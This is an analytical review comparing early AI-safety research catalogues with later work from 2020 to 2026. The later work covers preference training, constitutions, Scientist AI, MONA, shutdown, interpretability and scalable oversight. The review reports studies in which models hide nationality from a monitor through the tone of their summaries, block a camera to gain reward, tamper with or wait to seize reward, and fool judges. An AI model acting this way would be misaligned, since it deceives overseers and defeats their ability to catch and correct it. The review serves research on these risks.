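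The 2014 survey recommended attempting formal verification, but academics with no declared interest in AGI did much of the early work on verifying neural networks. Counting only papers from safety organisations would make formal verification look more neglected than it was, while counting every verification paper would credit the survey with work that would have happened anyway.

The field's growth isn't evidence that the catalogues succeeded either. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review, also finds increasing growth since 2016 but attributes part of it to the spread of deep learning. In a broader 2025 study, Arnscheidt, Wache and colleagues sorted 3,437 documents that mention global catastrophic or existential risk into ten clusters, based on how many references the documents shared. This is a good way to map topics, but documents can share references because they draw on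 the same earlier work, so the clusters can't show that one document influenced another.

### What later surveys kept

Five later works cover many of the same topics. *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*, by Jiaming Ji and others, first appeared in 2023. Three date from 2025: Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*; the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of an international meeting of researchers; and the latest *Shallow review of technical AI safety*, an annual list of who is working on what. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is written for governments and reviews the evidence.

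| Catalogue category | Nearest later heading |
|---|---|
| Value learning, value specification | Learning from feedback (Ji and others) |
| Safe learning | Learning under distribution shift (Ji and others); robust training (DeepMind) |
| Amplification, debate, recursive reward modelling | Scalable oversight (Ji and others); amplified oversight (DeepMind) |
| Corrigibility | Controllability (Ji and others) |
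| Intelligibility | Interpretability (Ji and others, DeepMind); white-box safety (*Shallow review*) |
| Confinement, checks and balances | Monitoring and access control (DeepMind); control (*Singapore Consensus*) |
| Formal verification | Guaranteed-safe AI (*Shallow review*) |
| Oracle AI | Scientist AI, a system meant to explain the world without acting in it (*Shallow review*) |
| Human-like AGI | Brain-like AGI safety (*Shallow review*) |
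| Many humans, many AIs | Multi-agent approaches (*Shallow review*) |
| Regulation | Governance (Ji and others); risk management (*International AI Safety Report*) |

Most of the technical categories have a counterpart in the later surveys, but only the subjects match, and none of the later headings repeats a coined term such as "prepotent". A survey that covers amplification or debate can also credit their inventors without citing Everitt or Hubinger.

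The standing of external constraints has changed most. Sotala and Yampolskiy recommended confinement as a first line of defence, for teams that might have taken no other precautions. Everitt and colleagues gave it little space. In DeepMind's plan, limits on what a model can reach and do are the second of two lines of defence, in case training has failed to give the model good aims.

Rohin Shah, first author of DeepMind's plan, had recommended ARCHES in his newsletter and commented on Hubinger's overview, so he knew both catalogues. The plan sorts risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, where no single one is at fault. They were the main subject of ARCHES, but the plan largely sets them aside to concentrate on misuse and misalignment.

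### What the catalogues lacked

Misuse is the catalogues' largest omission. The 2014 survey set it aside and Hubinger's criteria don't cover it, but later surveys devote much space to people who might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

They also discuss dangerous-capability evaluations, in which testers measure whether a particular model could help with such attacks. Critch and Krueger had asked for a theory that developers could use to determine when a system was prepotent, and for criteria to identify groups able to build one, but neither is a test that a company can run on a finished model before release.

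Developers' safety thresholds build on these tests. A company states in advance which abilities would require stronger safeguards or lead it to withhold a model. The closest entry in the 2014 survey is Wilson's proposed treaty, but it would have left the decision to governments, and the survey proposed no measurable trigger.

The catalogues don't cover monitoring written reasoning, because the systems of their time rarely produced any. Later language models work through a problem in words before they answer, and a person or another program can read those words for signs of a harmful plan. Hubinger's transparency tools had a similar purpose but would have examined the network's internal workings. OpenAI published GPT-3, an early large language model, within about two weeks of both his overview and ARCHES, so neither could cover what followed.

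The later surveys treat automated alignment research, in which AI systems do some of the work of making other AI systems safe, as a research programme in its own right, and the *Shallow review* has a heading called "Make AI solve it". Omohundro's plan in the 2014 survey was an early version of the idea, and Hubinger wanted a safe system partly for this purpose.

### The authors' later views

Sotala's list of his publications, *Academic Papers*, shows that he moved from studying responses to studying the danger itself. His later titles concern how quickly superintelligence might develop, the different ways AI might cause a catastrophe, and whether superintelligence would cause or prevent suffering on an astronomical scale. In 2019 he and Yampolskiy co-wrote a paper on the long-term future of civilisation with Hanson, Miller, Sandberg and Armstrong, whose proposals they had catalogued. Everitt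 went to work at DeepMind and Hubinger at Anthropic, where they could have passed on ideas from their catalogues without citing them.

Yampolskiy became much more pessimistic after the 2014 survey, which had described value learning and formal verification as somewhat promising. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he argued that nobody has shown the control problem to be solvable and that full control is impossible.

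He imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. A car under explicit control stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway, while one that interprets orders sensibly pulls over where it is safe. A third car works out that she needs a toilet and drives to a rest area, and a fourth decides that she would benefit from exercise and takes her to a gym without being asked. As the cars rely less on her instructions, she gains safety and convenience but loses control. He adds that a perfectly obedient machine ordered to disobey can neither obey nor disobey without breaking the order.

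The paradox shows only that no machine can obey every possible order. The same is true of employees, and companies still function well enough. Yampolskiy has a stronger argument, which is that overseers are limited in how well they can explain, predict and verify a system more intelligent than they are. Juric and colleagues had already used his 2019 paper on unexplainable AI to question whether explanations would help in the long run, since a system might give one that was plausible, wrong and harmful.

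Yampolskiy has put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99 per cent, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. Showing that control cannot be guaranteed does not by itself support the higher figure. Yampolskiy also argues that control would have to last for ever, so even a small risk would add up. If the chance of catastrophe were a constant 1 per cent a year, it would reach about 63 per cent after a century and 99 per cent after nearly 460 years. His estimate therefore requires either a much higher annual risk or a very long period in which people never learn to reduce it.

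## 2020 to 2026: internal constraints in practice

Since 2020, developers have adopted or researchers have proposed close counterparts to most of the internal constraints in the catalogues, including one that the 2014 survey rejected. The grades in the table depend mainly on whom the later researchers credit for each idea, and no entry is graded "guided".

| Catalogue entry | Nearest later work | Grade |
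|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Training language models on people's preferences | Resemblance |
| Value learning | The same training, viewed as inference about what people want | Resemblance |
| Top-down rules | Written constitutions and specifications | Resemblance |
| Oracle AI | Scientist AI | Shared ancestry |
| Formal verification | Guaranteed safe AI | Shared ancestry |
| High discount rates | Training on immediate reward only | Resemblance |
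| Approval-directed agents | The same training, with an overseer's approval added | Shared ancestry |
| Indifference to shutdown | Later work on shutdown and tampering | Shared ancestry |
| Human-like AGI | Neural networks trained on human writing | Resemblance |
| Evolved morality | None found | No successor |
| Intelligibility | Interpretability | Shared ancestry |

### The reversal on reinforcement learning

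Sotala and Yampolskiy considered reinforcement learning unworkable as a way to make an AGI safe. The approach was already old. The neuroscientist Warren McCulloch had described a machine that could infer the rules of chess by playing, and suggested that it could learn ethical behaviour in the same way.

Reinforcement learning has since become a standard way to shape how AI systems behave, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports that most state-of-the-art systems use it. Developers first train a language model to predict human text, which in Bengio and colleagues' view gives it no goals. Preference-based training then typically makes it goal-directed.

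The survey had described people giving rewards for ethical choices, but the inventors of preference-based training did not credit it, so the only link between the two ideas is their similarity.

The 2014 survey objected that a system trained with rewards might behave well only in situations like its tests, and might find unwanted ways to collect reward. The method's success does not refute these objections, because the survey never denied that rewards could produce useful behaviour.

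A video game experiment from 2022 illustrates the first problem. Langosco and others rewarded an agent only for collecting a coin, which normally lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The reward was correct, but the agent had learned the wrong goal, like the maze-solver in Hubinger's overview that looks for green arrows.

For the second problem, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed example. The group, at Google DeepMind, trained a language model to decide on invented loan applications without considering the applicant's nationality. The model first rewrote each application to leave out nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on this summary. Another copy of the model, which did not change during training, read the summaries and penalised any mention of nationality.

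The researchers designed the data so that whether an applicant earned more than she spent predicted the correct decision 70 per cent of the time, while her nationality predicted it every time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model soon incurred almost no penalties, yet it scored higher than it could have without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the applicants' nationalities and kept the original correct answers, its score fell sharply.

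The model had learned to hide nationality in the tone of summaries that looked like ordinary financial assessments. One applicant was a 38-year-old teacher who earned $61,468, spent $61,113 and wanted to borrow $5,000. When she was listed as Welsh, which in this invented world meant she should get the loan, the summary cited her very low debt-to-income ratio as a strength. When she was listed as English, it described her margin as extremely low and in need of careful consideration.

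A mistake in one run suggests that the penalty did not teach the model to hide what it was doing. The researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still hid nationality in the tone, probably because it was already unlikely to mention it before this training. The experiment therefore shows that a reward for results can teach a model to pass on information in a form its monitor misses, but not how often this happens outside a setting built to encourage it.

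### Taking control of the reward

The most serious objection in the 2014 survey was that a capable AGI would take control of its reward. Bengio and colleagues make the same argument using the analogy of a trained bear. A trainer can teach a cub tricks by giving it fish, but an adult grizzly can take the fish. An AI system that understood where its reward was stored could likewise change the reward directly.

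Such a system would also have a reason to wait. Suppose it earns one point for each request it satisfies and expects to satisfy half of the next hundred, for a total of 50 points. If it seizes the reward it gets 100 points, but if people catch it and switch it off first, it gets none. Seizing the reward is worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught is below 50 per cent, so the system does better to cooperate until the chance falls that low.

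Bengio and his co-authors base their argument on a 2022 proof by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne that, under certain assumptions, tampering is the best strategy for an advanced agent. Hutter also co-wrote the 2018 review. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey cites work by Ring and Orseau on agents that can give themselves the maximum reward. Some of these agents end up caring only about their own survival, and the survey mentions that people could promise to protect such an agent if it agreed to stay confined.

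The experimental evidence is much weaker than the theory. Leading models have attempted mild forms of tampering in situations that researchers designed for the purpose. The proof also applies only to an agent that maximises reward. Alex Turner's objection to Hubinger's criteria is relevant here too, because a system trained with rewards need not have reward as its goal. The coin experiment supports him to some extent, since the agent learned to run to the end of the level rather than to seek reward, but this result hardly makes the method look safer.

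### Preferences compared with value learning

Preference-based training shares a goal with value learning, which the survey ranked first among top-down approaches. Both are meant to find out what people want so that nobody has to write it down. In the survey's versions, a system would track its uncertainty about people's values, or work out what they would want if they were wiser, but preference-based training in its usual form does neither.

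In the earlier example, a household robot finds papers spread across the kitchen table. Suppose a hundred people compare a clip in which it tidies them away with one in which it leaves them, and seventy prefer the tidy table. Without its allowance for random answers, the 2017 formula gives tidying a reward about 0.85 higher, since ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. A robot that maximises this reward tidies every time. Dewey's value learner, with a 30 per cent chance that tidying would ruin a careful arrangement, left the table alone. The comparisons record how many people prefer the papers left where they are, but not how much those people would lose if the robot tidied.

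People's ratings also reflect what looks good to them. According to Farquhar and his colleagues, language models trained on such ratings can become sycophantic, telling users what they probably want to hear. A user who shows a model a bad business plan may give a higher rating to an answer that praises it, even though she would rather know the truth. The survey's example of the reluctant addict raises the same difficulty.

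Paul Christiano's work connects the two approaches more directly than any citation does. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe his early proposal to approximate the values that people would settle on if they had unlimited time to think. He later became first author of the 2017 paper on preference-based training. Since the early proposal was his own, this connection doesn't show that the survey influenced the paper.

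### From laws of robotics to constitutions

*Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk: A Survey* expresses doubt that anyone could make an AGI safe by giving it an ethical theory to follow. It cites the philosopher Wendell Wallach's argument that a machine would have to predict consequences without enough information, recognise which facts mattered, and keep its knowledge of the world up to date. The survey suggests that these difficulties might shrink once machines could learn in general, and language models suggest that this was partly right. A model that has read millions of examples of harm can usually apply a rule against helping people do harm, even though nobody has defined "harm" precisely.

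Developers now use written rules to train models. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and others at the AI company Anthropic had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers using a list of principles. A model then judged which of two answers fitted the principles better, and these judgements trained the reward function. In 2024 OpenAI published its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and whose instructions take priority when they conflict. In constitutional training the rules determine the reward, whereas the survey treated rules and reinforcement learning as alternatives.

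The closest precedent in the survey is a set of small programs by Michael and Susan Anderson and a colleague, rather than Asimov's laws. Each program started from a list of moral duties. Experts decided what to do in cases where the duties conflicted, and the program looked for general rules behind their decisions. The survey's criticism was that such a program could hardly learn a rule that did not fit the duties on its list. A language model is less limited because it has already learned a great deal of moral vocabulary in earlier training. But the resemblance is only in method, and people who already trained models on human judgements could easily have had similar ideas independently.

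Written rules still leave gaps. Bengio and colleagues point out that companies avoid tax while obeying the letter of the law, and that a complete list of unacceptable acts would be impossibly long. They cite research by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield on why contracts are always incomplete. Everitt and colleagues had also mentioned this line of work in 2018.

Even a simple instruction, such as to make only true statements, can be ambiguous to a language model that learned from human writing. In that writing, people who received such instructions sometimes lied or were mistaken, so false statements remain a plausible continuation. The aviation industry keeps the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a billion flight hours, and Bengio's group thinks nobody is close to measuring AI risks that precisely.

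### Oracles and the turn to agents

Sotala and Yampolskiy predicted that "Oracle AIs are unlikely to remain as pure oracles for long". By early 2025, the leading AI companies were focusing on agents that could plan and act across almost all the tasks people do. The prediction was right about the direction, although the survey's examples came mostly from finance and war. Convenience was reason enough to build agents, since an assistant that books a flight is more useful than one that explains how.

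Bengio's group proposes to go back to something like an oracle. Their Scientist AI would have a world model that produces theories to explain what people have observed, and an inference machine that uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer Y to a question X.

Suppose a doctor asks how likely a patient's fever is to come from an infection. Two theories fit the symptoms, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the probability of an infection is 0.9 under the first theory and 0.2 under the second, the answer is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. A language model predicts what a doctor would write about the case, whereas Scientist AI would treat a doctor's written opinion as one more observation, which might be honest, mistaken or a lie.

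The proposal relies on an analysis of what makes an agent dangerous. Bengio's group lists intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goals, and argues that most kinds of loss of control require a system with all three. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would affect the world only through its estimates. The analysis draws on work David Krueger did after co-writing ARCHES.

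On this account, a goal is a preference for one outcome over another. A program that learns to label photographs as accurately as possible has no such preference, but one that counts mistakes about cats twice as heavily as other mistakes does. A system could also influence the world without having a goal of doing so, for example if it predicted an election result and voters reacted to the prediction. Scientist AI could avoid this by predicting what would happen in a world where its prediction had no effect.

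The design answers one of the survey's objections to oracles fairly well. Sotala and Yampolskiy feared that an oracle might slant its answers to obtain more computers. If each question has exactly one correct probability, given the theories and the data, the system has no room to slant its answer. But a real network would only approximate that probability, and its errors would leave some room for bias. Bengio's group expects more computing power to reduce these errors, which would make the system safer as it became more capable. They say current training methods tend to make systems less safe as they become more capable.

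The other objection was that people would turn an oracle into an agent. The survey describes robots that locate snipers for soldiers, and remarks that if the soldiers always trust the robot, arming it would only remove the formality of a human pulling the trigger. Scientist AI would be just as easy to turn into an agent. A user could repeatedly ask what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, and have another program carry out each answer. Bengio and his colleagues admit this. They want another copy of the system to refuse dangerous questions, but say that technical measures must also be backed by laws and treaties.

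They also accept that companies may build agents anyway, and suggest using Scientist AI to block an agent's dangerous actions. The proposed rule is deliberately cautious and blocks an action if any plausible reading of a safety instruction puts the chance of a violation above a set limit. Suppose an instruction has two plausible readings, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and an action has a 1 per cent chance of violating the first and a 20 per cent chance of violating the second. The average chance is 6.7 per cent, which would pass a limit of 10 per cent, but the rule blocks the action because the second reading exceeds the limit. Everitt and colleagues had reported a similar idea from Kyle Bogosian, who wanted an AGI to remain uncertain about which moral theory is correct, so that it would typically avoid anything a plausible theory condemned as extremely bad.

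Bengio's group credits the oracle idea to a 2012 paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, which was also one of the survey's main sources on the subject. The group cites ARCHES only for the risks of autonomous agents, and does not cite the 2018 review. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. The 2025 paper is a research plan and contains no experiment, so it does not test its central claim that such a system could be highly capable without acquiring goals.

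### Proofs about the world instead of the program

In 2014 the typical subject of formal verification was an AGI that rewrote its own code. The survey describes the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that can change any part of itself once it has proved that the change would further its goals. Diana Spears had looked for learning methods guaranteed to preserve a system's safety constraints, so that nobody would have to recheck the system each time it learned.

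The later approach is to prove claims about a system's effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Bengio and others, calls for three components: a world model that describes the effects of the system's actions, a specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof, or at least a checkable bound on the probability of harm. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to developing such methods through Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple directed.

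One of the co-authors is Steve Omohundro, whose plan to use tightly restricted systems to help design more capable AI appears in the 2014 survey. Another, Clark Barrett, helped produce the proofs about small neural networks that impressed Everitt and colleagues in 2018. So researchers whose work the catalogues described were continuing it themselves. This is good evidence that the newer work and the catalogued proposals have shared origins, but it doesn't show that the researchers needed a catalogue.

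The new approach keeps the main weakness that Sotala and Yampolskiy identified. A proof's guarantee depends on its assumptions being correct, and there are now two large sets of assumptions, one in the world model and one in the specification. For example, a verifier might prove that a system managing a chemical plant never releases more than a permitted amount of a gas, but the proof would offer no protection if the model omitted a reaction between that gas and another. Bengio warns in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that imperfect specifications are a problem for this approach, and his group's response is the cautious blocking rule. A simple plant is a plausible early use, but nobody has proved that a large language model respects human values.

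### Short-sighted training

Farquhar and colleagues have tested a method that takes the survey's idea of a high discount rate to its limit. The method is also meant to address the two drawbacks noted in 2014, that an AGI might reach distant goals by short steps or neglect people's long-term interests.

An ordinary agent chooses the action that maximises r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁, r₂ and so on are future rewards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. A lower γ gives future rewards less weight. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, sets γ to 0, so the agent considers only the immediate reward. Such an agent would be useless at long tasks on its own, so an overseer adds a second reward for actions that she expects to help later. Because the agent relies on her foresight, it has no incentive to carry out a long plan that she would not understand.

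The simplest test took place in a small grid with two blocks, a hole and a camera. The agent earned one point for pushing a block into the hole and lost 0.01 for each move. The camera ended the game when it detected a block going in, but the agent could push one block in front of the camera and then put both into the hole. If the honest route takes six moves, it earns 1 − 0.06 = 0.94, while a fifteen-move trick earns 2 − 0.15 = 1.85, so an agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera. The MONA agent did not block it, because doing so earned nothing at that moment and the overseer's approval favoured moves towards the honest solution.

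The method also worked with a language model, which had to write ten test cases for a programming problem and then write a program that passed them. The model earned a reward for valid and correct tests, however easy they were. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it wrote easy tests that a poor program could pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on a hidden set of better ones. Both versions received the same rewards, but the final reward influenced how the model learned to write tests only in the ordinary version.

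The model in this test already programmed well, so the researchers created room for improvement artificially, by telling it that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They think this affected how it learned. In the loan experiment, MONA removed the hidden references to nationality, and the model's decisions were about as good as they could be without that information.

The approval has to be based on a prediction, not on what happens. When the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the result as approval, the hidden signals returned because the summary-writer learned to influence the copy. A human overseer who based approval on observed outcomes could make the same mistake.

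MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could look at the expected answers in its own tests and write a program that printed them. An agent trained with MONA would also be unlikely to discover a brilliant plan that its overseer could not appreciate. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably have withheld approval, so an agent trained with MONA would not have learned to play it. Because of this limitation, the researchers don't recommend the method for current systems. They developed it for later systems whose plans people may not be able to judge.

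The MONA researchers cite neither the 2014 survey nor the 2018 review, so the link with the survey's high discount rates is only a resemblance. They credit the idea of using approval to Christiano's 2014 posts on approval-directed agents, a source Everitt and colleagues also describe. Tom Everitt's later work influenced MONA more directly. The researchers used his method of diagramming an agent's incentives to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control future rewards, and they thank him for his advice.

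### Shutdown

Research on shutdown also draws largely on work that the catalogues had listed. The survey credits Stuart Armstrong with calculated indifference, and the camera game is based on a toy problem he published in 2015. MONA also produces a kind of indifference, since the agent gives no weight to the rewards its later self will receive. In principle this should weaken its motive to avoid shutdown, because most of what an agent loses when people switch it off is future reward. But an overseer could restore the motive by approving of actions that keep the agent switched on.

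The basic problem remains open. Bengio and colleagues cite the philosopher Elliott Thornley's 2024 work as evidence that even a reliable shutdown button is difficult to engineer. They propose avoiding the problem by building systems without lasting goals, which would have no reason to resist shutdown, but this helps only if companies use such systems in place of agents.

A working button is also of little use if people press it too late. The 2018 review includes a proposal by Arnold and Scheutz to test an agent's ethics continually in simulated situations, so that people would notice bad behaviour before it did much harm. The loan experiment shows that such tests could miss bad behaviour, because the dishonest model would have passed a check for open references to nationality every time. Its dishonesty showed only when the nationality was changed and the decisions were compared.

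### Human-like and evolved designs

Sotala and Yampolskiy's preferred alternative to value learning was an AGI that thought like a person. By 2018 the idea had several versions. Daniel Eth suggested emulating the brains of particularly moral people. David Jilk and others favoured brain-inspired designs, because people already know a lot about human drives and could anticipate the dangers. Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay proposed starting from values that all mammals share and letting a machine learn the details from human behaviour.

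Language models took another route, drawing their human-like qualities from their training data rather than their architecture. The survey did suggest that artificial neural networks might learn moral principles too complicated for people to write down, and language models have done this at least well enough to discuss moral questions sensibly. But their design came from research on predicting text, not from this suggestion.

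Bengio's group argues that a system trained to imitate people may learn to deceive and to protect itself, and that it would have advantages no person has, such as running many copies at once. Sotala and Yampolskiy had made much the same point about human-like designs, noting how often people abuse power. They also warned that a machine might behave like a person for quite different reasons, and then act unexpectedly in an unfamiliar situation. This warning is harder to test because it concerns what happens inside the system.

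The survey's evolutionary proposals fared worse, and no major developer is known to use artificial evolution to give its systems good morals. Mark Waser had argued that sufficiently intelligent minds would become cooperative, and András Kornai that rational agents would respect one another's rights. According to the survey, however, powerful AGIs might cooperate with one another and exploit people. Bengio's group gives the same warning about future agents, which might cooperate more easily than people do because they can communicate faster and perhaps inspect one another's workings.

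### Looking inside the system

When Everitt and colleagues made intelligibility a category in 2018, research on it had already produced some results. Tom Zahavy and others had mapped the activity in the top layer of a network that played Atari games, showing how the network represented its strategies. Chris Olah and others had made pictures of the features that image-recognition networks respond to.

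Olah later worked on the same problem in language models at Anthropic. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Trenton Bricken, Olah and others studied a small model in which a single neuron often responded to several unrelated things. They trained a second network to break down the activity of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, many of which had a recognisable meaning, such as legal language or DNA sequences. Olah was already doing this kind of research when the 2018 review cited him, so the work did not originate with the review.

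Such methods matter because a system's words can mislead. In the loan experiment, a person could have read every summary and found nothing wrong. A tool that detected a feature for "English" inside the model while it wrote about the teacher's finances might have revealed the problem. Detecting the feature would not have proved that nationality affected the decision, because a model may register an applicant's nationality without using it. The researchers would still have had to change the nationality, or suppress the feature, and see whether the decision changed.

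## 2020 to 2026: external constraints in practice

The 2014 survey described two external constraints, confinement and oversight by other AI systems. Oversight by other AI systems has since become a field of experimental research, and developers now use confinement when they test their models.

### Armstrong's chain in numbers

When Sotala and Yampolskiy discussed Armstrong's chain of overseers, they could not say how often a link in it would fail.

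*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tried to estimate this. In what it calls nested scalable oversight, a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one, and every step has to succeed.

They treated each link as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to defeat the oversight, and had up to fourteen language models play both roles. They used the results to give each model a separate Elo rating for each role. In this system, which comes from chess, an overseer rated G beats an opponent rated H with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)), so an overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in eleven. They measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

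Engels and colleagues expected skill at every such game to follow the same pattern as general ability increases. Below some minimum, extra ability makes no difference, as with toddlers at chess. Above it, skill rises steadily until the players have mastered the game, as adults have mastered noughts and crosses. They found the whole pattern in a simple counting game. For the four oversight games, they fitted lines to the ratings and used these to estimate how well a chain would work with the best number of steps.

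| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap in general ability | Role that gains more from general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Help five villagers to identify one secret enemy | 13.5 per cent | Overseer |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7 per cent | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a harmful change to a program | 10.0 per cent | Opponent |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a narrated role-play | 9.4 per cent | Overseer |

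The success rate in debate is barely better than guessing, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. It is far higher than in the other three games, where random play almost never wins and the chain fails at least 86 per cent of the time. For comparison, the US nuclear safety goal that Engels and colleagues cite is less than a one in 10,000 chance per year of damage to a reactor's core.

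These percentages are extrapolated from fitted lines and are not forecasts. They assume a 400-point gap, but the models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377. The opponents misbehaved only because the researchers had told them to. The researchers also measured single links and multiplied the results, although in a real chain one mistake could make the next more likely.

The conclusions about the number of steps depend less on the exact ratings. Suppose the target system is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role, and the overseer has a 400-point advantage when both players are equally able. With a single step, the overseer is 400 points behind and wins 9 per cent of the time. With two steps, the players are evenly matched at each step, so the chance that the overseers win both is 25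 per cent. With four, each overseer is 200 points ahead and wins 76 per cent of the time, which gives about a 33 per cent chance of winning all four. With ten, each overseer wins 86 per cent of the time, but the chance of winning all ten falls to 23 per cent.

If the game gives the overseer no advantage between equals, one step is best, and in this example it works about 1 per cent of the time. Splitting the gap into more steps does not help when each step favours the opponent. If the game strongly favours the overseer, the best number of steps approaches one for every 174 points of the gap. Armstrong's small steps can therefore help a great deal, but only where it is easier to catch cheating than to get away with it.

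In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps grew with the gap. In Backdoor Code, where opponents gained more from general ability, two steps were best over a middle range of gaps, and one step was best beyond that range. More able opponents in that game produced more changes that worked, but they were no subtler, since the overseers caught their working changes about as often as those of less able opponents.

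A chain would probably also have to work more than once. If each use had a 1 per cent chance of permanent failure and a company used the chain every month, the chance of no failure would fall to one half in less than six years.

Engels and colleagues cite neither Armstrong nor any of the four catalogues, so by the test used for the other entries, their chain counts only as similar to his. They trace their subject to Christiano's work on amplification, to recursive reward modelling and to the debate proposal that Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei published in 2018. Max Tegmark, one of the four researchers, co-wrote the 2016 research priorities and may well have known the survey, but the paper doesn't acknowledge it.

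### Debate with human judges and machine judges

A chain of overseers needs a way for the weaker party to judge the stronger. Debate is the most studied candidate, but until recently its results were discouraging whenever the judge could see the same material as the debaters.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate could correct people's mistaken beliefs. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, and ran five experiments with 507 participants in total. They arranged for about half the participants to begin with a wrong general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. A participant with that belief would choose between two statements about American policy towards such aircraft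 in the 1970s, one of which fitted the mistake. In the debate condition, the participant then read an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement in three turns of at most 100 words, and chose again.

In the debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Among people who instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for one statement whether or not it was true, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The comparison favours debate, but less than it appears to, because part of the 16-point gain only brought the debate group up to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Combining several people's verdicts, giving more weight to the confident ones, raised accuracy more, from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

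AI judges did not benefit in the same way. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent accuracy after reading the debates, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4, which dropped six points, and three other commercial models showed no significant change. Most of these models probably knew the facts already, so debate had little to add. Carro and colleagues also acknowledge that their statements were simple and that no subject experts had checked them. Still, the difference between human and AI judges matters for Armstrong's proposal, because people judge only the lowest link of his chain and machines judge the rest.

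Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for conditions under which a machine judge benefits from debate. One model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings, mainly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. In those three, the critic recognised errors better than the judge did, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising errors, and the judge did much less checking once the critic had responded. Elasky and colleagues note that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. They also found that a single critique gave almost all of the benefit, so longer exchanges may not be worthwhile when the aim is only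 to mark finished answers.

Training is a harder test, because a model in training can learn the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. The model wrote a solution and then, under different instructions, a critique of it. The judge then voted eight times. If six votes favoured the solution, the solution received a reward of 0.75 and the critique 0.25. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only for measurement.

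Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without one, and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap (2.1 of 4.7 points). The stability matters more than the two extra points, because developers who lack an answer key cannot see when accuracy has peaked and so would not know when to stop training.

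In early trials, the critic learned that the judge favoured long objections, so it wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but it also kept the critic from explaining complicated errors properly. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict it, and they report that a similar experiment by Wells and others did produce critics that won with spurious objections. Hubinger had warned of this in 2020.

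An experiment with panels of AI judges bears on the survey's other enforcement proposal, that AGIs of similar ability police one another. Carro and colleagues planted true beliefs in some judges and false beliefs in others, then let them discuss a debate they had all read. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5 per cent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels of seven drawn from different models, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent, so discussion tended to spread correct answers. The instructions for the mixed panels also gave the judges varied personal backgrounds, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the backgrounds from that of the different models. The results still support the survey's concern that most of the AGIs might share a flaw.

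The survey also noted that there might be no natural distinction between many AGIs and one distributed AGI. This was speculative in 2014, but in the mathematics experiment the solver and its critic were the same network, and they competed because of how they were rewarded. Engels and colleagues note that more advanced debaters might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

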